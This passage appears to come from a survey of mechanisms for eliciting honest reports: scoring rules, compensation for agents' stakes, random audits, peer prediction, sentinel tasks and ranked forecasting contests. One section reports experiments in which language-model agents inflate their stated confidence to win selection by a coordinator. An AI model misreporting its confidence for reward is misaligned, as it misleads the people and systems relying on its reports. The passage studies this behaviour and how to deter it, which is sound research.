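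When the payer averages the reports of n agents, the error is roughly (γ/β)(ℓ²/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where ℓ is how much spending increases when the average report rises from 0 to 1. Doubling ℓ quadruples the error, because agents gain more from exaggerating and each exaggeration changes spending by more.

Consulting more experts reduces the error if their combined stake stays the same. In the flood example, 20 experts who together receive 0.1% of the spending would cause an error of $250,000, compared with $5 million for one expert. But if each of the 20 receives 0.1%, their combined stake is 20 times as large and the error is still $5 million.

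For a family of decisions, Wüthrich and colleagues also give a payment rule that comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit. It penalizes errors more heavily where the decision is more sensitive to reports. For example, if spending changes only as the reported probability moves between 0.2 and 0.4, exaggerating from 0.3 to 0.35 costs the agent more than exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.75.

If the experts' stake in the decision comes from bribes, the payer can eliminate misreporting by making bribery unprofitable. In the model, a construction company bribes experts with a share of the city's total spending, including money the city would have spent anyway. A bribe that barely changes the spending therefore costs the company more than it brings in. In one example, the city spends between $30 million and $130 million and the company keeps 5% as profit. A budget of $100 million is enough to guarantee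 honesty from one expert, $5 million from 20 experts, and $1 million from 100. Smaller budgets might also work.

Paying for honesty was much less practical in a simulation of small loans, which Wüthrich and colleagues based on a study in Uganda. In that study, 75 farmers borrowed about $80 each and 32 people predicted who would repay. The simulation assumed that a briber would gain the full value of each loan. Ten honest predictions were enough for reasonable accuracy, but the lender needed about 100,000 predictors before it could pay for honesty and still profit from using their reports. Each predictor would then earn so little that they might not bother to judge the borrower carefully.

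### Paying to offset the stake

A payer who knows the agent's stake in the decision can adjust the payment to offset it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The hall's owner gives the weather forecaster a kickback if the mayor books the hall. Suppose the mayor books it when the reported probability of rain is at least 0.5, and pays the forecaster up to 100 under the quadratic rule. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.4, an honest report earns 76 on average, while a report of 0.5 earns 75 plus the kickback. A kickback of 5 therefore makes lying worthwhile.

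If the mayor deducts 5 whenever the ceremony is in the hall, a report of 0.5 earns 75 and the honest report is again the better choice. Boutilier calls this a compensation rule and proves that it works exactly when the payment and the agent's stake add up to a proper score. The mayor could instead add 5 whenever the ceremony is in the park. This has the same effect on the report, and the forecaster may accept it more readily. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide, but must be able to verify the decision afterward.

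The mayor has to know the size of the kickback. If it is 8 and the mayor deducts only 5, the forecaster is left with 78 for reporting 0.5, which is still more than they would get for reporting honestly. Asking the forecaster won't help, because they would understate the kickback to reduce the deduction. Boutilier derives limits on the misreport and on the payer's loss when the payer knows the stake only roughly. The limits are tighter when the payer knows the stake more precisely, and when the score penalizes errors more heavily near the probability at which the decision changes.

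### Why small lies pay near a cutoff

The mayor switches from the park to the hall at a single probability, so a tiny change in the report can change the decision. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in groups of language models. Each model proposes an answer and states its confidence, and a coordinator uses only the answers with the highest confidence.

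Suppose an agent believes its answer has probability q of being right. The coordinator won't select the answer if the agent reports a confidence of q, but will if it reports q + d. Selection is worth b to the agent, which is also paid η times its quadratic score. Reporting q + d instead of q lowers the expected score payment by ηd² but secures b, so the agent gains by lying whenever b > ηd².

If selection is worth 1 and η is 100, any agent less than 0.1 below the cutoff gains by lying. Quadrupling η to 400 only halves that distance, to 0.05. However large the score payment, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by lying. Wüthrich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for decisions that jump from one value to another. In some cases the decision will be off by at least a sixteenth of the jump, whatever the budget and however small the stakes.

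A larger η limits the damage, since an agent that exaggerates by d can displace an honest rival only if the rival's confidence is at most d higher. The payer could also replace the cutoff with a chance of selection equal to the reported confidence. An agent with b = 1 and η = 100 would then exaggerate by only 0.005, but every agent would have a reason to exaggerate slightly, and the payer would sometimes select poor answers.

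### Language models competing for selection

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate in this way. For each of 200 web-search queries, six agents proposed documents, and a coordinator selected two of the agents. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They recorded each agent's documents and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different descriptions of its payoff. The last column covers agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection.

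| Described payoff | Average change in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0 | 0% |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection plus a Brier payment | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The Brier (quadratic) payment cut the average exaggeration by about two-thirds but cut the share of agents crossing the cutoff by less than half. This fits the formula, which discourages large exaggerations more than the small ones that are enough to win a place.

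In these experiments, selection was worth 1 and η was also 1, so any lie that secured a place would have increased the agent's payout. An agent that maximized its payout would have crossed the cutoff whenever it could, but about half of the eligible agents did not. The models may have been reluctant to exaggerate, or may have failed to work out that exaggerating would increase their payout.

Initial confidence is also an imperfect measure of belief. When the experimenters repeated the question with no incentive, the answers differed from the initial ones by 0.185 on average, though the rises and falls may largely cancel out. Comparing the incentive conditions with the neutral request accounts for this variation, but it doesn't show what any single agent believed.

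To see how much damage exaggeration could do, Zhou and colleagues calculated each agent's most profitable report under the Brier payment. With these reports, the selected documents scored 0.328 on a standard measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.453 when the coordinator used the agents' initial confidence.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the most accurate initial confidence, with a Brier score of 0.138 compared with more than 0.5 for the Qwen models. But its most profitable reports were also the furthest from its initial confidence, by 0.668 on average. The program chose these reports, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek is less honest. An agent with low initial confidence has to overstate it more to reach the cutoff.

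### Charging an agent for displacing a rival

To remove the incentive to exaggerate, Zhou and colleagues combine Boutilier's compensation with random audits and a charge for displacing other agents. Suppose two agents compete for one place that is worth 1. One believes its answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, and its rival reports 0.6. The table shows the first agent's expected payoff with η = 1 if it reports honestly and if it exaggerates just enough to win.

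| Part of the payout | Reports 0.5 and loses | Reports 0.61 and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | +1 |
| Deduction to offset that benefit | 0 | −1 |
| Charge for displacing the rival | 0 | −0.60 |
| Credit of 1 if the selected answer is right | 0 | +0.50 |
| Quadratic score | +0.75 | +0.74 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The charge equals the value the rival's answer would have had in that place, based on the rival's report. An agent therefore gains from winning only if its own answer is more likely to be right than the rival's. The same logic makes honest bidding best in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The quadratic score is still needed because, without it, an agent with a 0.5 chance of being right would do equally well by reporting anything below 0.6.

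With compensation and the score alone, the lie would cost the agent only about 0.01, but the charge and the credit raise the cost to 0.11. The larger cost matters if the agent estimates its payouts roughly, because a small mistake is then less likely to make lying look profitable. An agent that calculates perfectly does best by being honest either way.

The credit and the score depend on whether the answer is right, and checking every answer may be expensive. The coordinator therefore audits a random sample, chosen without looking at the reports, and divides both payments by the probability of an audit. At an audit rate of 30%, audited agents get about 3.3 times the usual amount and the others get neither payment, so the expected payout stays the same.

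The coordinator also samples answers it didn't select, so agents can't safely lie about those. It can do this because it can check an unused answer, whereas the company could never learn how an unfunded project would have done.

Rare audits make payments erratic. Compared with full auditing, an audit rate of 10% multiplied the variance of payments by 15 in the search task and by 30 in a second task, where agents diagnosed database faults. In more than half of the rounds, the coordinator audited no one. The proof of honesty assumes that agents care only about their average payout, so a cautious agent might report differently.

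### Did the charge improve on simple compensation?

Zhou and colleagues compared the payment rules in the search task, this time giving the models a tool that listed the expected payout of every permitted report. The tool didn't mark the best report, and the models made the final choice.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Same selection as with initial confidence |
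|---|---|---|---|
| Brier payment only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier payment plus compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited rule with the charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Compensation accounted for nearly all the improvement. Adding the charge and the credit reduced crossings slightly further, but the coordinator's selection matched the one based on the initial confidence less often than under simple compensation, a statistically significant gap of seven percentage points. The models also picked the highest-paying report less often under the audited rule, in 86.7% of cases compared with 93.7%.

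The charge helped more when the experimenters added random errors to the payouts that a program used to choose each report. With moderate errors, 18.6% of reports changed the selection under simple compensation, compared with 11.2% under the audited rule. Simple compensation did about as well only when η was roughly eight times as large, which increased the score payments by the same factor.

The experimenters tested only the Brier payment without the tool, so these results don't show that language models would report honestly under either rule without it. Under the Brier payment, 75.3% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff with the tool and 51.6% without it. The two tests differed in other ways, but the increase suggests that helping agents calculate can increase lying if the payment rule rewards it.

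Both rules also depend on the coordinator knowing what selection is worth to the agent. When a program chose the best reports, both rules always produced the same selection as honest reports if the coordinator offset the benefit of selection exactly. When the offset was wrong by 5%, the selection matched in about 15% of cases under simple compensation and 46.5% under the audited rule.

The formula for profitable lies shows why such a small error matters. If a place is worth 1 and the coordinator deducts only 0.95, the agent still gains 0.05 from selection. With η = 1, lies of up to about 0.22 are then profitable under simple compensation. Under the audited rule, the agent also loses by displacing a better answer, so only lies of up to about 0.05 are profitable. If the coordinator deducts too much, agents have a reason to understate their confidence to avoid selection.

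A coordinator can calculate the deduction for benefits it hands out itself, such as a quota of future queries. The calculation would be much harder if the agent's developer gained customers whenever the system used the agent's answers, because the coordinator might not know how much those customers were worth.

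## Which checks and payment rules make honest reporting pay?

A payer who audits reports at random needs to know only an upper limit on what a lie could earn, because a penalty larger than necessary still deters lying. Offsetting an agent's stake in a decision instead requires knowing the size of that stake almost exactly.

### How a random audit deters a lie

Suppose a false report earns the agent v, the payer audits each report with probability p, and the agent loses F whenever an audit exposes a lie. Lying then brings in v − pF on average, so it doesn't pay if pF is at least v. For a lie worth 20, the payer needs these penalties:

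| Share of reports audited | Smallest penalty that deters the lie |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 5% | 400 |
| 1% | 2,000 |

At an audit rate of 20%, an agent who gains 20 by lying returns the 20 and pays a fine of 80, for a total penalty of 100. If audits detect only half of the false reports they examine, the total penalty has to double to 200.

Audits cost money and fines don't, so a payer would like to audit rarely and punish severely. If each audit costs 10, auditing 20% of reports costs an average of 2 per report submitted, and auditing 1% costs 0.10. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove that a larger penalty never makes the payer worse off in a model where audits never penalize an honest agent and every agent can afford the penalty.

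### What limits the penalty

Many payers can't impose fines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that harsh punishment would let a payer deter lying while checking very few reports, but that pay usually can't be negative. Someone who earns 30 for labelling a batch of data can lose at most 30. To deter a lie worth 20, the payer would have to audit two-thirds of the batches.

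Large penalties also punish honest mistakes. Suppose each report pays 5, and the payer audits 20% of reports and charges 100 for each wrong one. An honest agent who gets 5% of easy cases wrong pays an average penalty of 1 per easy case. If the agent gets 30% of hard cases wrong, the average penalty on those is 6, which is more than the pay, so the agent will turn them down. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes this trade-off for paid reviewers who lose money when their vote differs from the committee's decision. It reports simulations of penalty settings from 0.25 to 4 and recommends 2 to 3.

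An honest agent who makes no mistakes may still lose money because of rules that deter false claims. Zumer and colleagues show that when treating false claims more strictly also makes true ones harder to prove, legal costs consume part of the estate even though nobody lies.

Das and colleagues give two examples of real penalties. In Virginia, drivers who evade a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll, but a $50 toll would require a 33% chance. China fines unlicensed exporters of controlled goods five to ten times the turnover from the sale. At the top rate, a 10% chance of detection would deter even an exporter who would keep the entire turnover as profit.

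Losing future work can serve as a penalty when a fine can't. An agent who earns 5 a month more than in the next-best job, and expects to stay another 20 months, loses 100 if the payer ends the relationship. That loss is enough to deter the lie worth 20 when the audit rate is 20%. But the payer has to keep paying the extra 5 a month, because an agent who could earn as much elsewhere would lose nothing by being dropped. The threat is also weak against an agent who is about to retire or can register again under a new name. In Gujarat, the plants had used the same threat to discourage auditors from reporting violations.

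Agents differ in how much they lose when an audit exposes them. Suppose 90 agents would each lose 200, another 10 would each lose 40, and any of them would gain 20 from a lie. Auditing 10% of reports deters the 90, but deterring everyone requires auditing 50%. If each agent files one report, the payer needs 40 more audits to stop 10 more lies. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proves that a payer who must audit everyone at the same rate should aim for full deterrence only as audits become free. Some remaining misreporting therefore doesn't mean that the audits have failed.

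### Whom to audit

A payer can save money by auditing only the reports that an agent might gain by faking. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies an agent, such as a borrower, who alone knows how well a project turned out. The lender must pay to find out.

The repayment has to be the same for every outcome the lender doesn't check, because the borrower would otherwise report whichever of those outcomes required the smallest repayment. Townsend shows that the best contract of this kind sets a fixed repayment and checks only when the borrower reports a low return. This resembles an ordinary loan, where only a borrower who can't repay in full goes through bankruptcy. It also resembles an insurance policy with a deductible, where the insurer doesn't investigate small losses because policyholders don't claim for them.

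That result assumes that the lender either always or never checks a given report. Townsend shows that checking at random can do better. Suppose the project returns 20 or 100, and the borrower owes 20 after the low return and 60 after the high one. A borrower who made 100 and reports 20 keeps 80 instead of 40. If an audit that exposes the lie takes everything, auditing half of the low reports is enough, because lying then yields 40 on average, the same as honesty. If losing everything is unboundedly bad for the borrower, audits can be almost arbitrarily rare.

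In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) study a collector, such as a tax office, that chooses both payments and audit rates without knowing an agent's wealth. Under the best schemes, agents who report more wealth pay more and are less likely to be audited. The schemes also include rebates after an audit, although Border and Sobel assume the collector can't give an agent more than the agent has paid in.

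A rebate for honest agents makes posing as poor less attractive. Suppose the tax office wants poor taxpayers to pay 10 on average and rich ones to pay 60. If it charges 10 to everyone who reports being poor, a rich taxpayer who lies and escapes an audit saves 50. If it instead charges them 15, audits half of them and returns 10 to those whose reports prove true, honest poor taxpayers still pay 10 on average, but a rich taxpayer who lies and escapes an audit saves only 45.

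When the payer hands out money instead of collecting it, the reports to check are those that claim the most. Das and colleagues consider programs such as Supplemental Security Income, which pays monthly benefits to Americans who have less than $2,000 in countable assets and meet other conditions. Suppose a program pays 20, 60 or 100 depending on need, and a false claim costs twice the benefit claimed if an audit exposes it. To deter someone entitled to 20, each possible lie must be worth no more than 20:

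| Benefit claimed | Penalty | Audit rate | Expected payout from a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 120 | 33% | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 40% | 20 |

Nobody gains by falsely claiming the lowest benefit, so the program never needs to audit those claims. In practice, it would audit the others at slightly higher rates than these, so that lying is strictly worse than honesty. If audits are expensive, it may be cheaper to let people entitled to 20 exaggerate and deter only those entitled to more. Das and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the program gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets the audit rates.

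All these schemes rely on the auditor to report honestly, but an agent may bribe the auditor. *Monitoring and Collusion* finds that, if auditors and managers can make enforceable secret deals, the auditor's fee should depend on what the auditor reports. It notes that in practice the threat of lawsuits is the auditor's main incentive to report honestly.

### Paying for agreement with other agents

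An audit requires someone who can find out the ground truth. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and no inspector can establish the correct grade for an essay. In such cases the payer can use peer prediction, which bases an agent's pay on how its reports compare with those of other agents.

Suppose two loan officers separately read the same files and call each one "sound" or "doubtful". Each officer finds 80% of files sound. When one finds a file sound, the other does too 85% of the time. When one finds a file doubtful, the other agrees only 40% of the time, because doubtful files are rarer and harder to recognize.

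The simplest rule pays 1 whenever the two reports match. An officer who has doubts about a file then expects 0.4 from reporting them and 0.6 from calling the file sound. The rule therefore rewards officers for hiding their doubts, the information the bank most wants.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a correction, which Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) describe in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*. The bank still pays 1 if the officers' reports on the shared file match. It then compares the first officer's report with the colleague's report on an unrelated file, which the first officer hasn't read, and deducts 1 if those match. Agreement on unrelated files can only be luck, so the deduction removes what an officer would earn by chance. If the colleague is honest, the first officer expects these payouts:

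| Officer's impression | Report | Match on shared file | Match on unrelated file | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "Sound" | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Sound | "Doubtful" | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Doubtful | "Sound" | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Doubtful | "Doubtful" | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

Honest reporting now earns more in both cases. An officer with doubts still expects the colleague to disagree, but the colleague is twice as likely to call this file doubtful as a random one, and the rule rewards that difference. The bank can add 1 to every payment so that nobody owes money.

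### Agreeing without reading the file

Agents can also match each other's reports by coordinating. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of a website that collects reviews of plumbers. It pays a customer $1.54 for a good review or $2.62 for a bad one, but only if the review matches another customer's. The website calculated these amounts from what customers believe about plumbers. An honest customer expects $1.34 after good service and $1.60 after bad, in each case a dollar more than from lying.

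Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, but if they all agreed to report bad service every time, each would earn $2.62. Jurca and Faltings fix this by comparing each review with at least four others and paying more when all but one match. Even a good plumber occasionally disappoints a customer, so perfect agreement is a sign of coordination.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, officers who call every file sound earn nothing, because their reports match just as often on unrelated files. Honest officers average 0.08 per file. But an officer whose colleagues all call everything sound can't gain by being honest alone, so the habit could persist. Officers may also prefer to call everything sound if the 0.08 isn't worth the effort of reading a file.

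Officers could earn even more by agreeing on an irrelevant detail. If they called a file sound whenever the applicant's surname came in the first half of the alphabet, their reports would always match on shared files and about half the time on unrelated ones. Each would earn 0.5 per file, six times the honest payout, without learning anything about the applicant. Frongillo and colleagues mention that essay graders could similarly base their reports on an essay's first word.

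### Graded impressions and yes-or-no reports

In the loan example, each officer formed one of two impressions. Frongillo and colleagues study the more realistic case where an agent forms a graded impression but must report "high" or "low". In their main example, several reviewers grade an essay. Each reviewer's impression is the essay's quality plus a personal error, and quality and error each follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread. A reviewer should therefore expect a colleague's impression to be half as far from average as their own.

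Suppose the teacher asks reviewers to report "high" for any impression above 0.1, and pays for plain agreement. A reviewer with an impression of 0.11 expects a colleague's to be about 0.055, below the cutoff. The colleague has about a 48% chance of reporting "high", so the reviewer does better by reporting "low". When reviewers just above the cutoff do this, the effective cutoff rises, perhaps to 0.13. Reviewers just above the new cutoff then have the same reason to switch, and eventually everyone reports "low". If the cutoff starts below zero, the same process ends with everyone reporting "high".

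Subtracting agreement on unrelated essays prevents this collapse, but the cutoff still moves. In the bell-curve example, it drifts back to zero, where reviewers call half of the essays high, whatever standard the teacher announced. If loan officers' impressions followed the same pattern, officers who began by calling 80% of files sound would shift their cutoff until they called only half sound. Frongillo and colleagues find that two other, more complicated rules have the same stable cutoff in the bell-curve example.

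The payer can work around the drift by combining reports. In the bell-curve example, if four reviewers each call half of the essays high, and the teacher passes any essay that at least one of them calls high, 80% of essays pass. The problem is also smaller when impressions fall into separate groups, because few agents then have an impression close to the cutoff.

Asking for a ranking avoids the cutoff. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay reviewers for each pair of items that they and a colleague put in the same order. A reviewer who finds essay A only slightly better than essay B should still expect that a colleague is more likely to prefer A. They prove that honest ranking is best even for cautious reviewers, assuming that no item looks better than another before anyone reads it and that reviewers are more likely to see two items in the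 right order than in the wrong one. Reviewers could still coordinate by ranking the items in the order listed. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best applicant is good enough for a loan.

### How many audits is peer prediction worth?

Xu and colleagues propose a measure called spot check equivalence for comparing peer prediction with audits. It is the share of tasks a payer would have to check against the ground truth to motivate agents as well as a given peer-prediction rule does. A value of 0.5 means the rule motivates agents as well as checking half of the tasks would.

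To find the spot-checking rate that matches a peer-prediction rule, the payer scores agents with the rule on tasks with known answers and measures how closely the scores correlate with the quality of the agents' reports. The payer then scores the same agents by spot checks and searches for the checking rate that gives the same correlation. If there are no known answers, the payer can add random errors to one agent's reports and measure how far that agent's score falls relative to the usual spread of scores.

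In one simulation, 50 agents each labelled 50 tasks, with five agents and four possible answers per task. When agents made 60% of the maximum effort, paying them for plain agreement was more effective than checking 60% of the tasks. A more general version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule was slightly less effective than checking half.

Plain agreement did better here partly because the simulated agents could choose how hard to work but couldn't lie about what they saw, so the comparison leaves out plain agreement's main weakness. The value of peer prediction also fell sharply when agents made little effort, because each agent's score then depended on colleagues' careless reports. Giving each agent more tasks improved the generalized rule but not plain agreement.

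In 2016, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had reached the much more pessimistic conclusion that adding peer prediction to spot checks doesn't reduce the number of checks a payer needs. Xu and colleagues trace the difference largely to an assumption that agents who make no effort all see the same signal and so agree perfectly. They show that the 2016 theorem applies only to rules with a spot check equivalence of zero. But they accept that signals that take little effort to see are a real problem. People who rate a chatbot's answers, for instance, can more easily agree on which one sounds authoritative than on which one is true.

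### Weaker pay and hidden formulas

A payer can reduce the reward for distorting a report instead of checking more. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained why this may be best when the payer can measure only part of the work. In their model, the more effort an agent puts into one task, the harder it is to put effort into another, so a bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest.

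Suppose a loan officer on a fixed salary spends four hours a day processing applications, which the bank can count, and four hours interviewing applicants, which it can't. Each unit of bonus for processing adds two hours of processing and removes one hour of interviews. The value to the bank is the product of the two, because neither is much use without the other:

| Bonus | Hours processing | Hours interviewing | Value to the bank |
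|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus works better than a salary alone, but a large bonus works worse. If each processed application also created a temptation to inflate a rating, the best bonus would be even smaller.

The payer can also hide how the formula weights different measures. American law schools know how U.S. News ranks them, and some have created temporary jobs for their own graduates to raise their reported employment rate. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) ask when concealing the weights would reduce this kind of gaming. In their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks that the payer values, and only the agent knows which is easier for them. No published linear pay formula, or menu of such formulas, will make the agent work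 on both tasks regardless of which one they find easier.

Suppose the payer instead announces that a coin toss at the end of the year will decide which task earns 3 per unit and which earns 1. An agent who puts ten units into one task earns either 30 or 10, while one who puts five into each earns 20 for certain. Both choices average 20, so a cautious agent will split the effort unless one task is much easier than the other.

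Ederer and colleagues find that hiding the weights works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent is very cautious and the payer measures performance precisely. A published formula is better if the payer knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't cautious enough, or if the payer has little need for balance between the tasks. A payer who hides the weights also has to offer higher wages to compensate the agent for the risk. Hiding the weights does little to deter an agent who can inflate every measure at once, because doing so raises the agent's pay whichever weights apply.

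### When an AI system does most of the work

Many companies now have an AI system draft an answer and pay a person to check it, but the person can approve the draft without checking it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying for accuracy becomes less effective at preventing this as the AI system improves.

Suppose the system is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of its errors at a personal cost of e²/2. The company pays R for each correct final answer. Effort changes the answer only when the system was wrong, so more effort raises expected pay at a rate of Rp and the reviewer chooses e = Rp. To keep effort at 0.8, the company has to pay:

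| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 800 |

The reviewer's effort costs only 0.32 per task in every row. Building on Bastani and Cachon (2025), Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p under any linear accuracy-based rule. More complicated rules may slow this growth but can't stop it if pay depends only on whether answers are correct. The proof also covers random spot checks and rules that pay reviewers for agreeing with each other. Two reviewers who both approve the same system's drafts will nearly always agree.

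The result depends on pay never being negative. If the company could fine the reviewer 80 for each error that got through, then at an error rate of 1% the reviewer would make the same effort and pay only 0.16 per task in fines on average. But at an error rate of 0.1% the fine would have to rise to 800, and few reviewers could pay it.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. On a random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the company shows the reviewer a wrong draft and pays a bonus if the final answer is correct. If 10% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 8, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, regardless of how accurate the AI system is. The expected bonus is 0.64 per task, compared with about 80 for accuracy-based pay at an error rate of 1%.

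The company has to know the correct answers to the sentinel tasks, and time spent on them produces nothing new. Reviewers also must not be able to recognize the planted errors without doing the work. The company can create these errors by altering correct drafts, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes. It can also reuse real errors that earlier reviewers caught, though these may be scarce if the system rarely fails.

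Yin and colleagues tested the method on an election survey and a set of protein data. To reach the same statistical precision, it needed roughly 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the protein data than standard ways of choosing which items to label. But the reviewers were simulated and followed the model's formula for effort, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

### What each method requires

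These methods differ in what the payer has to know and in who bears the cost:

| Method | What the payer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | The ground truth for a sample of reports, and an upper limit on the gain from lying | Audits, and penalties for honest mistakes |
| Peer prediction | Independent reports on the same tasks, and many similar tasks | Several agents doing the same work |
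| Weaker pay | A rough idea of how much a bonus diverts effort from unmeasured work | Less effort on measured work |
| Hidden weights | Cautious agents, and measures they can't all inflate | Higher wages to compensate for risk |
| Sentinel tasks | Known answers, and control over what the agent sees | Bonuses, and time spent on planted tasks |

Audits are the natural choice if the payer can afford to find out the truth and agents have something to lose. Of these methods, audits also have the strongest field evidence, although it comes from an experiment in Gujarat that combined them with other changes. If checking is possible but expensive, the payer can audit a few reports and use peer prediction for most of them. The audits could reveal that officers were agreeing on surnames, which comparing their reports with one another would not show.

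## What happens when only the top-ranked agents are paid?

Even a proper scoring rule can reward misreporting if the payer gives a prize to the agent with the highest score and nothing to the rest. An agent then cares only about its chance of finishing first, and a report that lowers its average score can raise that chance. Witkowski and colleagues explain that payers still like such contests because one large prize, such as the $1 million Netflix offered for better predictions of film ratings, attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to administer.

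### Why exaggeration wins prizes

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters predict one event. The first believes it has a 0.8 chance of happening, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first believes has a probability of 0.2. By reporting 0.91 instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, raising that chance of winning to 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, this exaggeration lowers the forecaster's expected score only from 0.84 to 0.83.

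If one of two agents reports 0.91 to outrank its rival when the event happens, the rival has the same reason to go above 0.91, and both keep raising their reports until they reach 1. If a coin toss breaks ties, each then wins half the time. Neither gains by returning to an honest report, because it would win only if the event didn't happen. The payer learns only that both agents think the event is likely.

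The best forecaster in a contest can have no chance of winning if she reports honestly. In an example from *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by reporting above 0.9 or below 0.1, and then she wins half the time.

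### Caring about both score and rank

Many forecasters want a good score as well as a high rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model a forecaster whose payoff combines a proper score with a bonus for beating a rival. They find that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate their reported probabilities toward 0 or 1.

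A simple version shows how the exaggeration grows. Suppose the forecaster puts weight w on winning and 1 − w on the quadratic score, and thinks the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A report of r then wins with probability r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. This is the linear score, which rewards claims of certainty. The best report balances it against the quadratic score. Its distance from 0.5 is the belief's distance from 0.5 divided by 1 − w, until it reaches 0 or 1:

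| Weight on winning | Report at belief 0.6 | Report at belief 0.7 | Report at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An honest, well-informed rival makes the exaggeration worse. The rival will probably report a high number if the event is going to happen, so the forecaster has to report a higher one to win. If the rival's beliefs are accurate, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and based on separate information, a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 and a weight of 0.2 reports 0.83 instead of 0.75.

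Lichtendahl and Winkler note that competition can therefore make forecasters look overconfident even when their beliefs are sound. A payer who understands the incentive can correct for the exaggeration, as with the branch manager's claims, until reports reach the maximum. With a weight of 0.5, a report of 0.9 means a belief of 0.7, but a report of 1 could come from any belief of 0.75 or more.

### A basketball contest on Kaggle

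Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest by planning for rank in this way. Entrants predicted the games of the US college basketball tournament on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, Landgraf described building one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit, then searching for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, which earned a prize.

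In interview excerpts published in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated the chance of a top-five finish at 15% with honest probabilities and 25% with the optimized submission, based on 10,000 simulations of the tournament and the rival submissions. The 25% estimate relied on using both entries that Kaggle allowed, so some of the increase may come from the second entry. One win also can't show that the strategy worked, since an honest entry might have won too.

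### Incentives on forecasting platforms

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the public platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. Some Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few forecasters. Good Judgment recruited "Superforecasters" from the top 2% on its open platform, so rank mattered there even without a cash prize.

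In a simulated tournament with five questions, each requiring a range of possible values, one forecaster knew the true odds and faced 30 less accurate rivals. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting the answer to one question, and 17.3% when distorting two. Distorting a single answer helped much less when the tournament had about ten or more questions.

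In a simulated contest with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters chose the question whose probability they thought was closest to 50% and randomly answered 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly.

Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell also used a scoring method that would have distorted reports even if every forecaster cared only about the score. They averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% at the start instead of 10%.

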